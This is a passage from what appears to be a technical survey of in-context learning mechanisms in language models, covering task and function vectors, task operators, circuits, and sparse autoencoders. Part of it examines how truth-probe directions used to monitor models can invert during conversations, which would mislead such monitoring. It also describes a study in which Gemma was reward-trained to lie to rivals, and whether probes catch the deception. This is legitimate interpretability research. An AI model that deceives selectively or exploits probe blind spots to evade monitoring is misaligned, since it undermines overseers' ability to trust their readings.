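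The geometry held for Markov chains in which the next state depended on up to ten earlier ones, so long memory alone didn't cause the failure. It broke down when no fixed number of recent tokens was enough to predict the next one. Program code has nested structure with this property, so an analyst can't assume that a task vector would capture a prompt containing code. It is still unknown which kinds of natural text a task vector can summarize.

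### Symbols that get their meaning from the prompt

Selection seems least plausible when the prompt has to define its own symbols. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on products in finite groups, which are finite sets of elements with a well-behaved rule for combining them, like the hours on a clock under addition. They assigned the symbols to elements at random for every sequence, so the weights could not store a fixed meaning for any symbol.

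Suppose a, b, c and d stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a four-hour clock, and the prompt is "ba = b, bb = c, bd = a, bc =". The answer is d, because 1 + 2 = 3. If c stood for 0 in the next sequence, "bc" would equal b instead. The model can find d without working out the numbers, because combining b with different partners in a group always gives different results. The three facts in the prompt therefore rule out b, c and a, leaving d.

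The model used this elimination strategy, among others, and was nearly perfect even on eight-element groups it had not seen in training. Todd and colleagues also found a single head that copies the answer from an earlier statement of the same fact. If the model is asked for "bc" and the prompt contains "cb" but not "bc", the head copies the answer to "cb", even in groups where the order matters and that answer may be wrong.

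A third strategy combines two simpler operations. Every group has an identity element, such as 0 on the clock, that leaves the others unchanged. If a question contains the identity, the answer is the other symbol. One head raises the scores of both symbols in the question, and another lowers the score of the symbol that earlier facts show to be the identity. Neither head alone produces the answer. The researchers triggered the first operation by adjusting the activations, which made both symbols about equally likely. They then inserted a false fact that made one symbol look like the identity, and the second head suppressed that symbol.

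This model gets its meanings entirely from the prompt but learned its strategies in training. Listing these strategies also helps explain the model's failures. Some questions require it to chain facts, such as deriving xy = z from gh = y, xg = f and fh = z. It answered only about 60 percent of these correctly with 50 facts in the prompt, and 57 percent with 100. Its performance collapsed on arbitrary product tables that obey none of the rules of a group.

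A pretrained language model can also use a fixed circuit to fill in a new table for each prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 attention heads write each sentence's class into the activations at the label that follows it. About 90 later heads compare the new sentence's class with these entries and copy the matching label.

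The lookup never worked for some classes, such as the third letter of a word or whether a word counted as odd or even, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. The activations at the position where the model has to answer didn't represent these properties in a form the circuit could use. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the entries by hand, accuracy rose from chance (50 percent) to 71 percent. The lookup could therefore use the class information once it was present, but the demonstrations could not create it. This is the best evidence here that context is limited to what training provides, although the study covers only short sentences with two possible labels.

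One apparent case of construction remains in dispute. When Llama 3.1 8B reads a long random walk between words on a hidden grid, its activations for the words become arranged like the grid, which could mean it has built a map. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation, in which the model copies whatever word followed the current one earlier. This always gives a valid step, because every step of the walk goes to a neighbouring word. Removing the attention heads that do this copying substantially worsens performance.

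In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues argue that the model both copies from the prompt and infers the overall structure. When they mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, they found the two shapes in separate directions of the activations. Patching the final activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt made the model favour neighbours on the grid, even for connections that the ring prompt had never shown. But the grid prompt could have shown those connections, so the patch may only have carried over the result of copying. A single steering vector, which holds less information about particular connections, recovered 45 percent of the overall difference between the prompts but was much less effective on the unseen connections.

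### When a prompt can combine existing parts

Attackers who can't add code to a program sometimes use return-oriented programming. They overwrite part of the program's memory with a list of addresses of code snippets already in the program. The processor then runs the snippets in the order the attackers chose. A complete inventory of the program's code wouldn't show what the attack does, even though it would contain every instruction the attack uses.

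A prompt could work in the same way. If a model had ten circuits that it could chain in any order, with repeats, it could run $10^3 = 1{,}000$ different three-step procedures. The prompt would select every part but also construct the sequence, so it would make no sense to ask which of the two it does. It is more useful to ask whether the weights also fix how the parts connect. They appear to in Wessel's circuit, where the same three stages always run in the same order, and a list of the parts and their connections explains nearly everything.

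There is little evidence yet on freer combinations. *BDH-CQ* (2026) tested a recurrent model on coloured grids. On most colour layouts, the model learned from examples in its context to combine reflecting a pattern with moving it, but it solved none of 72 problems that combined swapping colours with moving. It solved only 26 of 72 problems that involved colour swapping alone, so the failure may not be due to combining the operations.

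A better test would use operations that a model performs reliably one at a time. Researchers could train a small transformer on demonstrations of doubling, tripling, adding three and other operations, separately and in some ordered pairs, but never pair doubling with adding three. The prompt "4 → 11, 6 → 15, 5 →" then requires doubling before adding three, and the answer is 13. The prompt "4 → 14, 6 → 18, 5 →" requires adding three before doubling, and the answer is 16.

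The researchers would inventory circuits using only single-operation prompts, then run the new pairs with every head outside the inventory set to its average output. Gao and Gao found that the choice of average strongly affects the result of such a test. Their circuit did no better than random heads when the averages came from ordinary text, but it did clearly better when they came from similar prompts.

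If the listed heads are enough for both orders, the prompt is probably connecting existing parts in an order that the weights don't fix. If only one order works, the weights probably fix the connection. If both orders work but need heads not on the list, the list is incomplete, and perhaps lacks the components that connect the parts.

Correct answers alone wouldn't show that the model combined the operations, because it could also fit the formulas $2x + 3$ and $2x + 6$ directly. To check, the researchers could take the first prompt and replace the activations for 10, the intermediate result, with those for 12 from a run that tripled 4. If the model adds three to an intermediate result, its answer should change from 13 to 15.

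They could also disable the doubling circuit and add more demonstrations. If doubling came back with the weights unchanged and no overlooked backup circuit, the context would have built a replacement. Gao and Gao's result suggests that doubling wouldn't come back.

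## Can what the context sets up be captured and moved?

A malware analyst can test whether a copy of an unpacked function is complete by calling it from another program with new inputs. Since 2023, researchers have run a similar test on language models. They copy part of the run-time state that a prompt such as "hot → cold, day → night, big →" produces into a run that has no examples, and check whether the model still does the task.

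### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied a single activation from one prompt to another. For antonyms, their method runs the model on a prompt such as "hot → cold, day → night, up →" and records the residual vector at the last arrow, at a middle layer, as the task vector. The model then runs on "big →" alone, with the task vector replacing the arrow's own vector at the same layer. Because the first prompt ends with "up" and not "big", the task vector can't simply contain the answer "small".

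They tested 18 tasks with single-token answers on models with up to 30 billion parameters. The method kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy that the models had with demonstrations, compared with 10 to 20 percent without the vector or the demonstrations. They also put the vector for one task at the last arrow of a prompt that demonstrated another, where the model could still attend to the demonstrations. The model mostly followed the vector. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a prompt that turned them into "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77 and 78 percent of the time.

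Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They shuffled the answers in a prompt, as in "hot → night, day → cold", and replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the more they credited the head. If $A$ is the set of the best heads and $\bar{a}_h$ is the average output of head $h$ at the last token, the function vector is

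$$v = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h$$

They add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, whereas a task vector replaces what was there. They used ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On queries that GPT-J could answer with ten demonstrations, its accuracy with none was 5.5 percent. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5 percent, while adding the average of the whole residual vector raised it only to 9.5 percent. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2 to 83.8 percent.

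Todd and colleagues found that the function vector stopped working when they added it in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to process it. They conclude that the vector triggers a procedure instead of carrying it out, and compare it to a reference to a function in a program. Such a reference works only where the function exists. If a memory address is copied into a different program, it may point to other code, or none. A function vector works in a new run because the new run uses the same weights, much as Wessel's vector needed the model's retrieval heads.

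Not every model that learns in context forms a clean task vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) trained transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks such as linear regression. The models could do the tasks from examples, but their task vectors were noisy. The paper introduces a training method to encourage better ones.

### Replacing one position or all of them

A more recent experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five demonstrations of one task and replaced activations with those from another task. They counted a transfer when the model's answer was right for the second task. From layer 4 onward, a simple classifier could always identify the task from the activation at the last token of the demonstrations. But replacing that activation never transferred the task at any of the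 28 layers. Setting it to zero in a middle layer did no harm, which suggests that the model didn't depend on the task information at that position.

Replacing the activations of all the demonstration tokens at layer 8 worked much better for one pair of tasks. When activations from prompts that demonstrated capitalising a word replaced those in prompts that demonstrated repeating it ("cat → cat cat"), the model capitalised 96 percent of the time. Replacing only the activations of the demonstrations' output tokens gave 94 percent, and replacing only those of the input tokens gave 0 percent, so the output tokens evidently carry most of the information about the task.

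The 96 percent is far from typical. Cheng and Zhang report a mean of 16.7 percent over all 56 ordered pairs of their eight tasks, but the individual pairs in their table average about 12 percent. Seven pairs reached 50 percent. In one of these, capitalising replaced doubling a number and apparently succeeded every time. Capitalising "17" leaves it unchanged, however, so the model may only have copied its input.

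Small changes of format could block the transfer. Activations from a capitalising task had no effect on a version of the same task whose answers ended in a full stop. Counting letters didn't transfer between answers written as "5" and answers written as "five". Repeating a word did transfer to a version with a comma between the two copies, 90 percent of the time. Cheng and Zhang infer that the demonstrations set up a template for the output more than an abstract rule. But the template isn't tied to particular words, because classifying sentiment transferred at 95 to 100 percent between the labels "positive/negative" and "good/bad". They allow that the model might infer a rule and store only its result as a template.

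A single function vector works where replacing a single position fails, and I think position explains this better than averaging over prompts does. The last arrow comes after all the demonstrations, so heads there can collect information from every one, and a function vector sums what the best of those heads collected. Cheng and Zhang tested earlier positions. If the last token draws equally on five demonstrations, changing one leaves the other four in the majority. Their counts roughly fit this: replacing up to seven of about 19 output tokens did almost nothing, replacing ten transferred the task 10 percent of the time, and replacing all of them did so 90 percent of the time. Cheng and Zhang suggest that function vectors succeed because averaging over prompts captures information spread across the demonstrations, but this can't be the full explanation, since the activations they inserted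 were also averages over ten prompts.

### How demonstrations add up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured this collecting directly. They took function vectors from single prompts, without averaging over prompts, which confirms that averaging isn't essential. To find what the $i$-th demonstration contributes, they blocked the last token's attention to all the others and recorded the resulting vector $v_i$. They then fitted the function vector of the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

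$$v \approx \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$$

Although the weights $\lambda_i$ were the same for a whole batch of prompts, the sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector, and injecting the sum recovered most of the real vector's effect. An analyst can therefore attribute most of a function vector to particular demonstrations.

The demonstrations also affect one another's weights. In a prompt that demonstrates the past tense, "cut → cut" and "put → put" are also consistent with copying the word, while "go → went" rules copying out. Suppose the first two each contribute $(1,1)$ and "go → went" contributes $(2,0)$, where the first coordinate stands for "past tense" and the second for "copy". With equal weights, the weighted sum is $(1.33, 0.67)$, a ratio of two to one for the past tense. If "go → went" has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the sum is $(1.6, 0.4)$,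 a ratio of four to one.

Wang and colleagues found such a shift in prompts where three of ten past-tense examples were unambiguous. The three received 61 percent of the attention that went to examples in the intact model, but only 32 percent, about an equal share, when the examples were prevented from attending to one another. Swapping queries, keys and values between the two conditions showed that most of the improvement in the function vector came from this shift of attention. Changes to the values sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. All the tasks were simple mappings from one word to another, so it's unclear whether longer procedures add up in the same way.

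Adding demonstrations together can also lose information. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration whose input and output are weighted sums of the original inputs and outputs. They derive this for transformers with linear attention, where one demonstration with input $\bar{x}$ and output $\bar{y}$ gives the matrix $\bar{y}\,\bar{x}^\top$. This matrix has rank one, so it turns every input into a multiple of the same vector $\bar{y}$. (The rank-one patch described earlier is a different object, made to be exact for one token.)

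Consider a task that exchanges $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Keeping the two demonstrations separate gives the correct matrix, and adding them first gives another:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

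The second matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$, halfway between the right answer and the wrong one. The sum no longer shows which output belonged to which input.

Dong and colleagues prove that no rank-one matrix can map $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ unless $y = x$ or $y = -x$. A rank-one matrix's outputs all lie on one line, so $x$ and $y$ must both lie on it, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$, which returns $x$ only if $c$ is 1 or −1.

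They tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. With a task vector, the model changed lower-case letters to capitals correctly 91 percent of the time and capitals to lower case 99 percent of the time. When the task was to switch each letter to the opposite case, it scored 55 percent, usually producing the right letter but guessing the case. With the demonstrations in the prompt, it scored 100 percent on all three tasks. As predicted, the task vector worked better on two exceptions. The model scored 98 percent on copying, which matches $y = x$, and 73 percent on antonyms (83 percent with demonstrations), which match $y = -x$ if the vectors for opposite words point in opposite directions.

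The proof doesn't cover softmax attention or MLP layers, so for real models this is a successful prediction, not a theorem. A simpler reason for the failure may be that a vector recorded after a lower-case query already contains "answer with a capital", which would be wrong for half of the later inputs.

### Task operators

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact property of softmax attention. A head's output, before the final projection, is $u = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the attention to token $i$ and $v_i$ is its value. Let $C$ be the set of demonstration tokens and let $w$ be the total attention to everything else. Without the demonstrations, softmax would divide the other tokens' attention by $w$ so that it still summed to one, and the head's output would be

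$$u' = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i \notin C} \alpha_i v_i$$

The output with the demonstrations is therefore

$$u = w\,u' + b, \qquad b = \sum_{i \in C} \alpha_i v_i$$

The demonstrations shrink what the head would have produced anyway and add a term of their own.

Suppose $w = 0.4$, $u' = (1,0)$ and $b = (0, 0.6)$. Then $u = (0.4, 0.6)$, and adding the fixed vector $(-0.6, 0.6)$ to $u'$ gives the same result. Suppose the head attends less to the demonstrations on another input, so that $w = 0.8$. If it takes the same mixture of values from them, $b$ shrinks to $(0, 0.2)$ and the output should be $(0.8, 0.2)$, but the fixed vector still gives $(0.4, 0.6)$. If $w$ stays at 0.4 and $u'$ changes to $(0,1)$, the output should be $(0,1)$, but the fixed vector gives $(-0.6, 1.6)$. A fixed vector is right only when neither $w$ nor $u'$ varies in a way that matters.

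If we replay the exact $w$ and $b$ for every head and token, each layer receives the same inputs as in the original run, and the model gives the same answer without the demonstrations. But as with the exact weight patches, we can find these values only by running the model on that input with the demonstrations. To get reusable values, Xiong and colleagues run 32 different queries with the same eight demonstrations and average $w$ and $b$. They keep a separate average for each fixed token of the prompt's format, such as "Output", but use a single average for all the query's tokens and another for all the tokens the model generates. They call this set of averages a task operator.

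The averages lose whatever depends on the input. If half the queries have the first pair of values above and half have the second, the averages are $w = 0.6$ and $b = (0, 0.4)$. For $u' = (1,0)$ they give $(0.6, 0.4)$, which is wrong for both halves. In practice, most values varied little. Across four models and three tasks, $w$ had a standard deviation below a tenth of its mean in 81 percent of the places measured, and the $b$ vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in 92 percent. Averaging over positions also did little harm. On a task that reversed a list of letters, using separate values for each position gave scores 2 to 10 points lower than using shared ones, probably because each separate estimate used less data.

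This stability may depend on the choice of tasks, because none of them has queries whose answers appear in a particular demonstration. With Mazzawi and colleagues' invented dictionary, $b$ would have to contain a different definition for each question, and an average would blend the definitions.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over two Qwen3 and two Llama models.

| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
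|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0 | 44 | 35 | 69 | 69 |
| Singular to plural | 4 | 65 | 50 | 76 | 79 |
| Capitalise letters | 0 | 90 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a list | 0 | 4 | 7 | 46 | 45 |
| Remove duplicates | 0 | 4 | 20 | 34 | 43 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57 | 64 | 60 | 77 | 83 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 24 | 27 | 26 | 38 | 43 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22 | 23 | 21 | 28 | 31 |

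Xiong and colleagues tried two other methods. One performed about as well as using no demonstrations, and the other did no better than task vectors on most tasks. Results also differed between models, which the averages don't show. On MATH500 and GPQA, the demonstrations and the operators gave the Llama models little or no benefit.

Reversing a list shows most clearly what the operator adds. In Qwen3-4B, an operator that acted only on the format's fixed tokens scored 8 percent, and one that also acted on the query and the generated tokens scored 39 percent. When Xiong and colleagues kept only one part of the operator, either $w$ or $b$, at the fixed tokens and refitted it, accuracy fell to zero on the first five tasks in the table. The version with only $b$ amounts to adding a fixed vector at every head, which evidently works less well than adding a single well-placed vector, perhaps because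 the errors build up from layer to layer.

### Why a working copy is not yet an explanation

Single vectors work best for tasks that the model can nearly do already. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With the vectors, every model scored at least 82 percent on past tenses and plurals, and no more than 39 percent on reversing a word. Within each model, accuracy with the vectors correlated with accuracy without them ($r$ between 0.72 and 0.87). The prompts also named the task, as in "antonym(big) =", so the vectors only had to make the model follow an instruction that was already in the prompt.

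The form of the answer also matters. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted vectors for two tasks on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". Accuracy at finding the negating word was about 90 percent in GPT-J and 80 percent in Qwen3-4B on sentences the models got right with ten demonstrations. Accuracy at finding the part of the sentence that the word negates was between 0 and 50 percent, depending on the model and the required answer format. One vector can therefore carry a familiar mapping with short answers, but rearranging a sequence takes an operator that acts at many positions. Nobody has shown that either the vector or the operator can carry facts found only in the prompt.

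It can be hard to tell what a copy contains, even when it works. Hendel and colleagues translated their vectors into tokens using the model's output matrix. The vector for French-to-English translation gave words such as "English" and "translate". Nadaf did the same with vectors that worked more than 90 percent of the time and got incoherent lists. An operator is longer than these vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers of 32 heads each, it contains about 132,000 numbers for every type of token it acts on.

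We also can't tell what a task's vector contains from the task's name. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly at right angles when they come from prompts in different formats. Other heads represent the concept more consistently across formats, but those heads do not drive in-context learning.

A similar doubt applies to operators. Xiong and colleagues used the operator made for GSM8K on MATH500. Qwen3-4B scored 51.2 percent with it, the same as with the operator made for MATH500, and 23.6 percent with neither. They take this as evidence of a reusable reasoning component. But they read each answer from the words after "The answer is", so the gain may come partly from the model learning to finish in that format, and the scores alone can't separate that effect from better reasoning.

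A stricter test is to move only the operation into a different domain. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, measured how Qwen2.5-7B's activations differ between finding the next number and finding the previous one. Shan then added the difference for a given number to a run that was finding the next letter, to see whether the model would favour the previous letter. To pass, the difference had to do better than random vectors of the same length and differences taken from other operations. Of 36 combinations of operations, domains and wordings, only this one, from numbers to letters, passed in both halves of the experiment. Most of the others were never tested, because the model didn't do the underlying tasks reliably enough.

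An explanation should also let an analyst predict failures before replaying the copy. Dong and colleagues came closest to this. They used a simplified transformer to explain how a task vector forms, and predicted from that explanation, without reading the vector's values, that it would fail at switching between upper and lower case but not at antonyms.

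## Do internal directions keep their meaning as a conversation goes on?

A vector copied into a new run can have its intended effect even if no one knows what it contains. To interpret such vectors, researchers usually compare them with directions whose meaning they have already worked out. For example, they might find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, or build a dictionary of thousands of features and label each one. They do this once, on a large sample of text, and then rely on the labels in every later run.

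Reverse engineers treat a disassembly listing in much the same way. When an engineer works out that the code at some address checks a password, they write this next to the address and trust the note from then on. But the note is valid only until the program overwrites that address, so a packed program needs a new listing for each phase. The label on a direction may also become wrong as a conversation goes on, if the model comes to use the direction for something else. This can happen without anything being overwritten, since a direction is only a way of reading numbers that the model computes afresh at every token.

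### Factuality directions that invert

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions, balanced so that "Yes" was right as often as "No". They ran each question through Gemma twice, once with "Yes" as its reply and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. This shows how Gemma represents each answer, whether or not it would have chosen that answer itself.

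They then fitted a logistic regression, which finds a direction that separates the activations for right answers from those for wrong ones. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to question $q$ along this direction, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the right and wrong answers, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\right]$$

Suppose the right answer to one question scores 3 and the wrong answer −2, while the right and wrong answers to a second question score 1 and −1. The margin, which is the right score minus the wrong score summed over both questions, is 5 + 2 = 7. If the scores later become −1 and 2 for the first question and 0 and 1 for the second, the margin is −3 − 1 = −4. The direction still separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but the wrong ones are now on the side labelled "factual".

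A very short prompt was enough to cause this. In it, a user declares that it is opposite day and the model gives two wrong answers, including that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica. The researchers had fitted the direction on questions with no preceding conversation. On new questions, the opposite-day instruction greatly weakened the separation, and the two wrong answers reversed it. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern.

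The direction may never have represented factuality. In an ordinary context, the right answer is also the one the model is supposed to give, so the regression can't separate the two. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, labelled according to the facts, and fitted new directions that had to work in both settings.

The new directions also inverted. The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same in both. The margin for questions about the conversation's own topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way, as its accuracy in percent shows:

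| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The chakras result is clearer than the consciousness one, because people can dispute the right answers about consciousness. It also shows a risk of monitoring a model this way. Someone who checked the direction against general facts during that conversation would have found it working correctly, even though its readings on the subject under discussion were reversed.

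Gemma had not written either conversation, but the results were similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the readings flipped back and forth with the speaker. Adding an exchange in which the model criticises its claims about chakras moved the margin much of the way back, but not above zero. Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the readings very little, and a story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them somewhat more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma changed a little less than the largest one, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

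Steering can go wrong for the same reason. The researchers fitted a direction at the token just before the answer. Steering Gemma along it made "Yes" more likely when there was no prior conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation. A successful test in one long conversation therefore doesn't show that a steering vector is safe to use in another.

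Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and they acknowledge that asking a question may change the state they want to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found such an effect in *Don't Ask*, where they tracked directions for states such as happiness and boredom in eight models over ten-turn conversations. Asking the model to rate its state moved the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. The margin compares two answers to the same question, so any shift they share cancels out, but a shift that affected right and wrong answers differently depending on the conversation would still change the margin.

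### What the direction may have stood for all along

Lampinen and colleagues think the changes reflect the role that the model is playing, not a change in what it knows. If so, the direction may have had one meaning throughout, such as what the current speaker takes to be true. Consider a question whose true answer is "No":

| Context | True answer | Answer the model should give | Answer the speaker believes |
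|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | No | No | No |
| Opposite day | No | Yes | No |
| Chakras conversation | No | Yes | Yes |

The refitted directions had to work in the first two contexts, which rules out "the answer the model should give" as their meaning. They could still represent either truth or the speaker's belief, which agree in both contexts because someone playing opposite day knows the facts. These two first differ in the chakras conversation, where the direction follows the speaker's belief. Tracking belief would also explain why the readings flipped during the argument and why fiction had little effect, since someone writing a story doesn't claim it is true. This explanation is only a reconstruction, because nobody has fitted a direction on contexts that separate all three possibilities.

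Evidence from explicit role-play fits less well. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters. They scored claims now known to be false that the character would have accepted, such as the belief in a luminous aether among Darwin's contemporaries. The model adopted the identity every time, yet a truth direction fitted on plain statements still placed these claims close to other falsehoods. The claims scored somewhat higher than falsehoods the character would have rejected, but stayed on the false side. A prompt that names a character may work more like a story, where the pretence is open, than like a conversation that gradually takes on a role. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies also used different models and fitted their directions on different data.

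Fine-tuning can change an internal direction more than prompting can. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama in a way that made it broadly misaligned, its truth direction turned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.58 between the old and new directions. Labels made before such training describe the earlier model, much as an old code listing describes an earlier version of a program.

Jayabahu (2026) gives the clearest example of a badly chosen direction in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Once the model lied to rivals every time, Jayabahu fitted a truth direction on conversations with allies and measured it by AUROC, the chance that a random example with bit 1 scores above a random example with bit 0. A score of 0.5 is no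 better than guessing, and 0 is a perfect reversal. The direction scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a direction fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The low score was therefore due to the choice of direction and did not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the data could not show which one the first direction represented. The second fit used about twice as much data, so mixing contexts may not explain all of the improvement. The direction may also reflect a stored copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A direction fitted on both kinds of conversation again reached 1.000, but only in deeper layers, and no model lied reliably in that version.

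A direction fitted to predict correctness on first answers can follow something else later in the conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) fitted a direction to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then left it unchanged as the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction's score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. The score rose on 79 of the 80 questions that the model still got wrong after the user asked again. It therefore followed the answer the model kept, whether or not that answer was correct. Llama-3-8B showed some evidence of this pattern, but the pattern did not hold up on new questions in four other models.

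How much context changes a truth direction also depends on the layer. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared truth directions with and without relevant context in four models. The two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but never coincided. Context that contradicted what the model had learned turned the direction more than context that agreed with it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that directions from early layers mostly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, so a large turn there may have little to do with truth. This early-layer effect can't explain the inversions in Gemma, which occurred in nearly all the layers where factuality was readable.

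Some directions stop working in longer texts. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained probes on three-line reconstructions of group conversations to detect whether a model would decide to speak, but the probes performed near chance on the complete conversations. Other directions kept working when Martorell and Bianchi had models rewrite replies from their conversations, for example in the happiest or the saddest way possible. The directions ranked the rewrites in the expected order in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was significant in 31.

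### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Most dictionaries of features come from sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long list of directions. If the columns of a matrix $D$ are the directions and $z_t$ records how strongly each one is active at token $t$, training minimises

$$\sum_t \left( \lVert x_t - D z_t \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \right)$$

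where $R$ penalises active entries. A typical dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has about 16,000 directions for activations with 2,304 dimensions. As Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, explain, another language model usually writes the label for each direction after reading text samples on which it was active. They ask whether such labels could hide a dependence on context. When they steered Llama 3.1 with labelled features, the results varied with the layer, the strength of the push and the context.

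Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the training objective itself builds in a false picture of language. Minimising the sum is equivalent to looking for the most probable codes $z_t$ under the assumption

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_t e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

This is a product of separate terms for each token, so it treats the concepts active at one token as independent of those active at the next. It also implies that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution at token 500 as at token 5. But a passage about Harry Potter usually stays on that subject, and a reader needs to keep more in mind as a story develops.

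They measured both properties in two language models. The intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary from text to text, rose steadily with position but stayed almost constant in artificial data whose statistics didn't depend on position. The activations at the previous 500 tokens also accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance of the current activation. Chance would explain about 22 percent, because 500 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions capture that much of a random vector, but 80 percent is far too high for independent tokens.

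Suppose a dictionary can use at most 20 directions per token, but the activations vary in 30 ways. Lubana and colleagues prove that a dictionary with too low a limit, like this one, must use different sets of directions for some nearly identical activations if it still reconstructs the activations well. A gradual change in the context could then look like a sudden switch of features. This fault differs from the one in the chakras conversation in that the labels may all be right while the dictionary breaks up what the context has added.

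Their alternative, temporal feature analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

$$x_t = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

An attention layer builds the predictable part $z_{p,t}$ from earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder describes what is left, the new part $z_{n,t}$. The method reconstructed activations about as accurately as standard dictionaries. The predictable part made up about 80 percent of the reconstruction's size, but the new part accounted for most of the variance.

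The predictable part recovered structure that the standard dictionaries mostly missed. In stories, its codes were similar for tokens within an event and different across events. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, its codes linked the words according to the correct reading, while the standard dictionary's codes matched the misleading one. In dialogues, its codes separated the user from the assistant and changed smoothly within each turn. When a prompt consisted of a random walk on a graph, they also showed the graph's layout. Researchers disagree about whether a model given such a prompt builds a map or only copies. Replacing the last token's code with that of another point on the graph changed the model's predictions as expected for four of nine points. With the other codes, this worked for none.

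This is good evidence that activations contain slowly changing context that standard dictionaries describe badly, but that context is harder to interpret. The researchers could label features in the new part by the usual method, but they studied the predictable part, which can have a great many active entries at once, mainly through similarities and maps. They also assume that the new part is independent from token to token, which they admit may be false.

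### Dictionaries trained over tokens and turns

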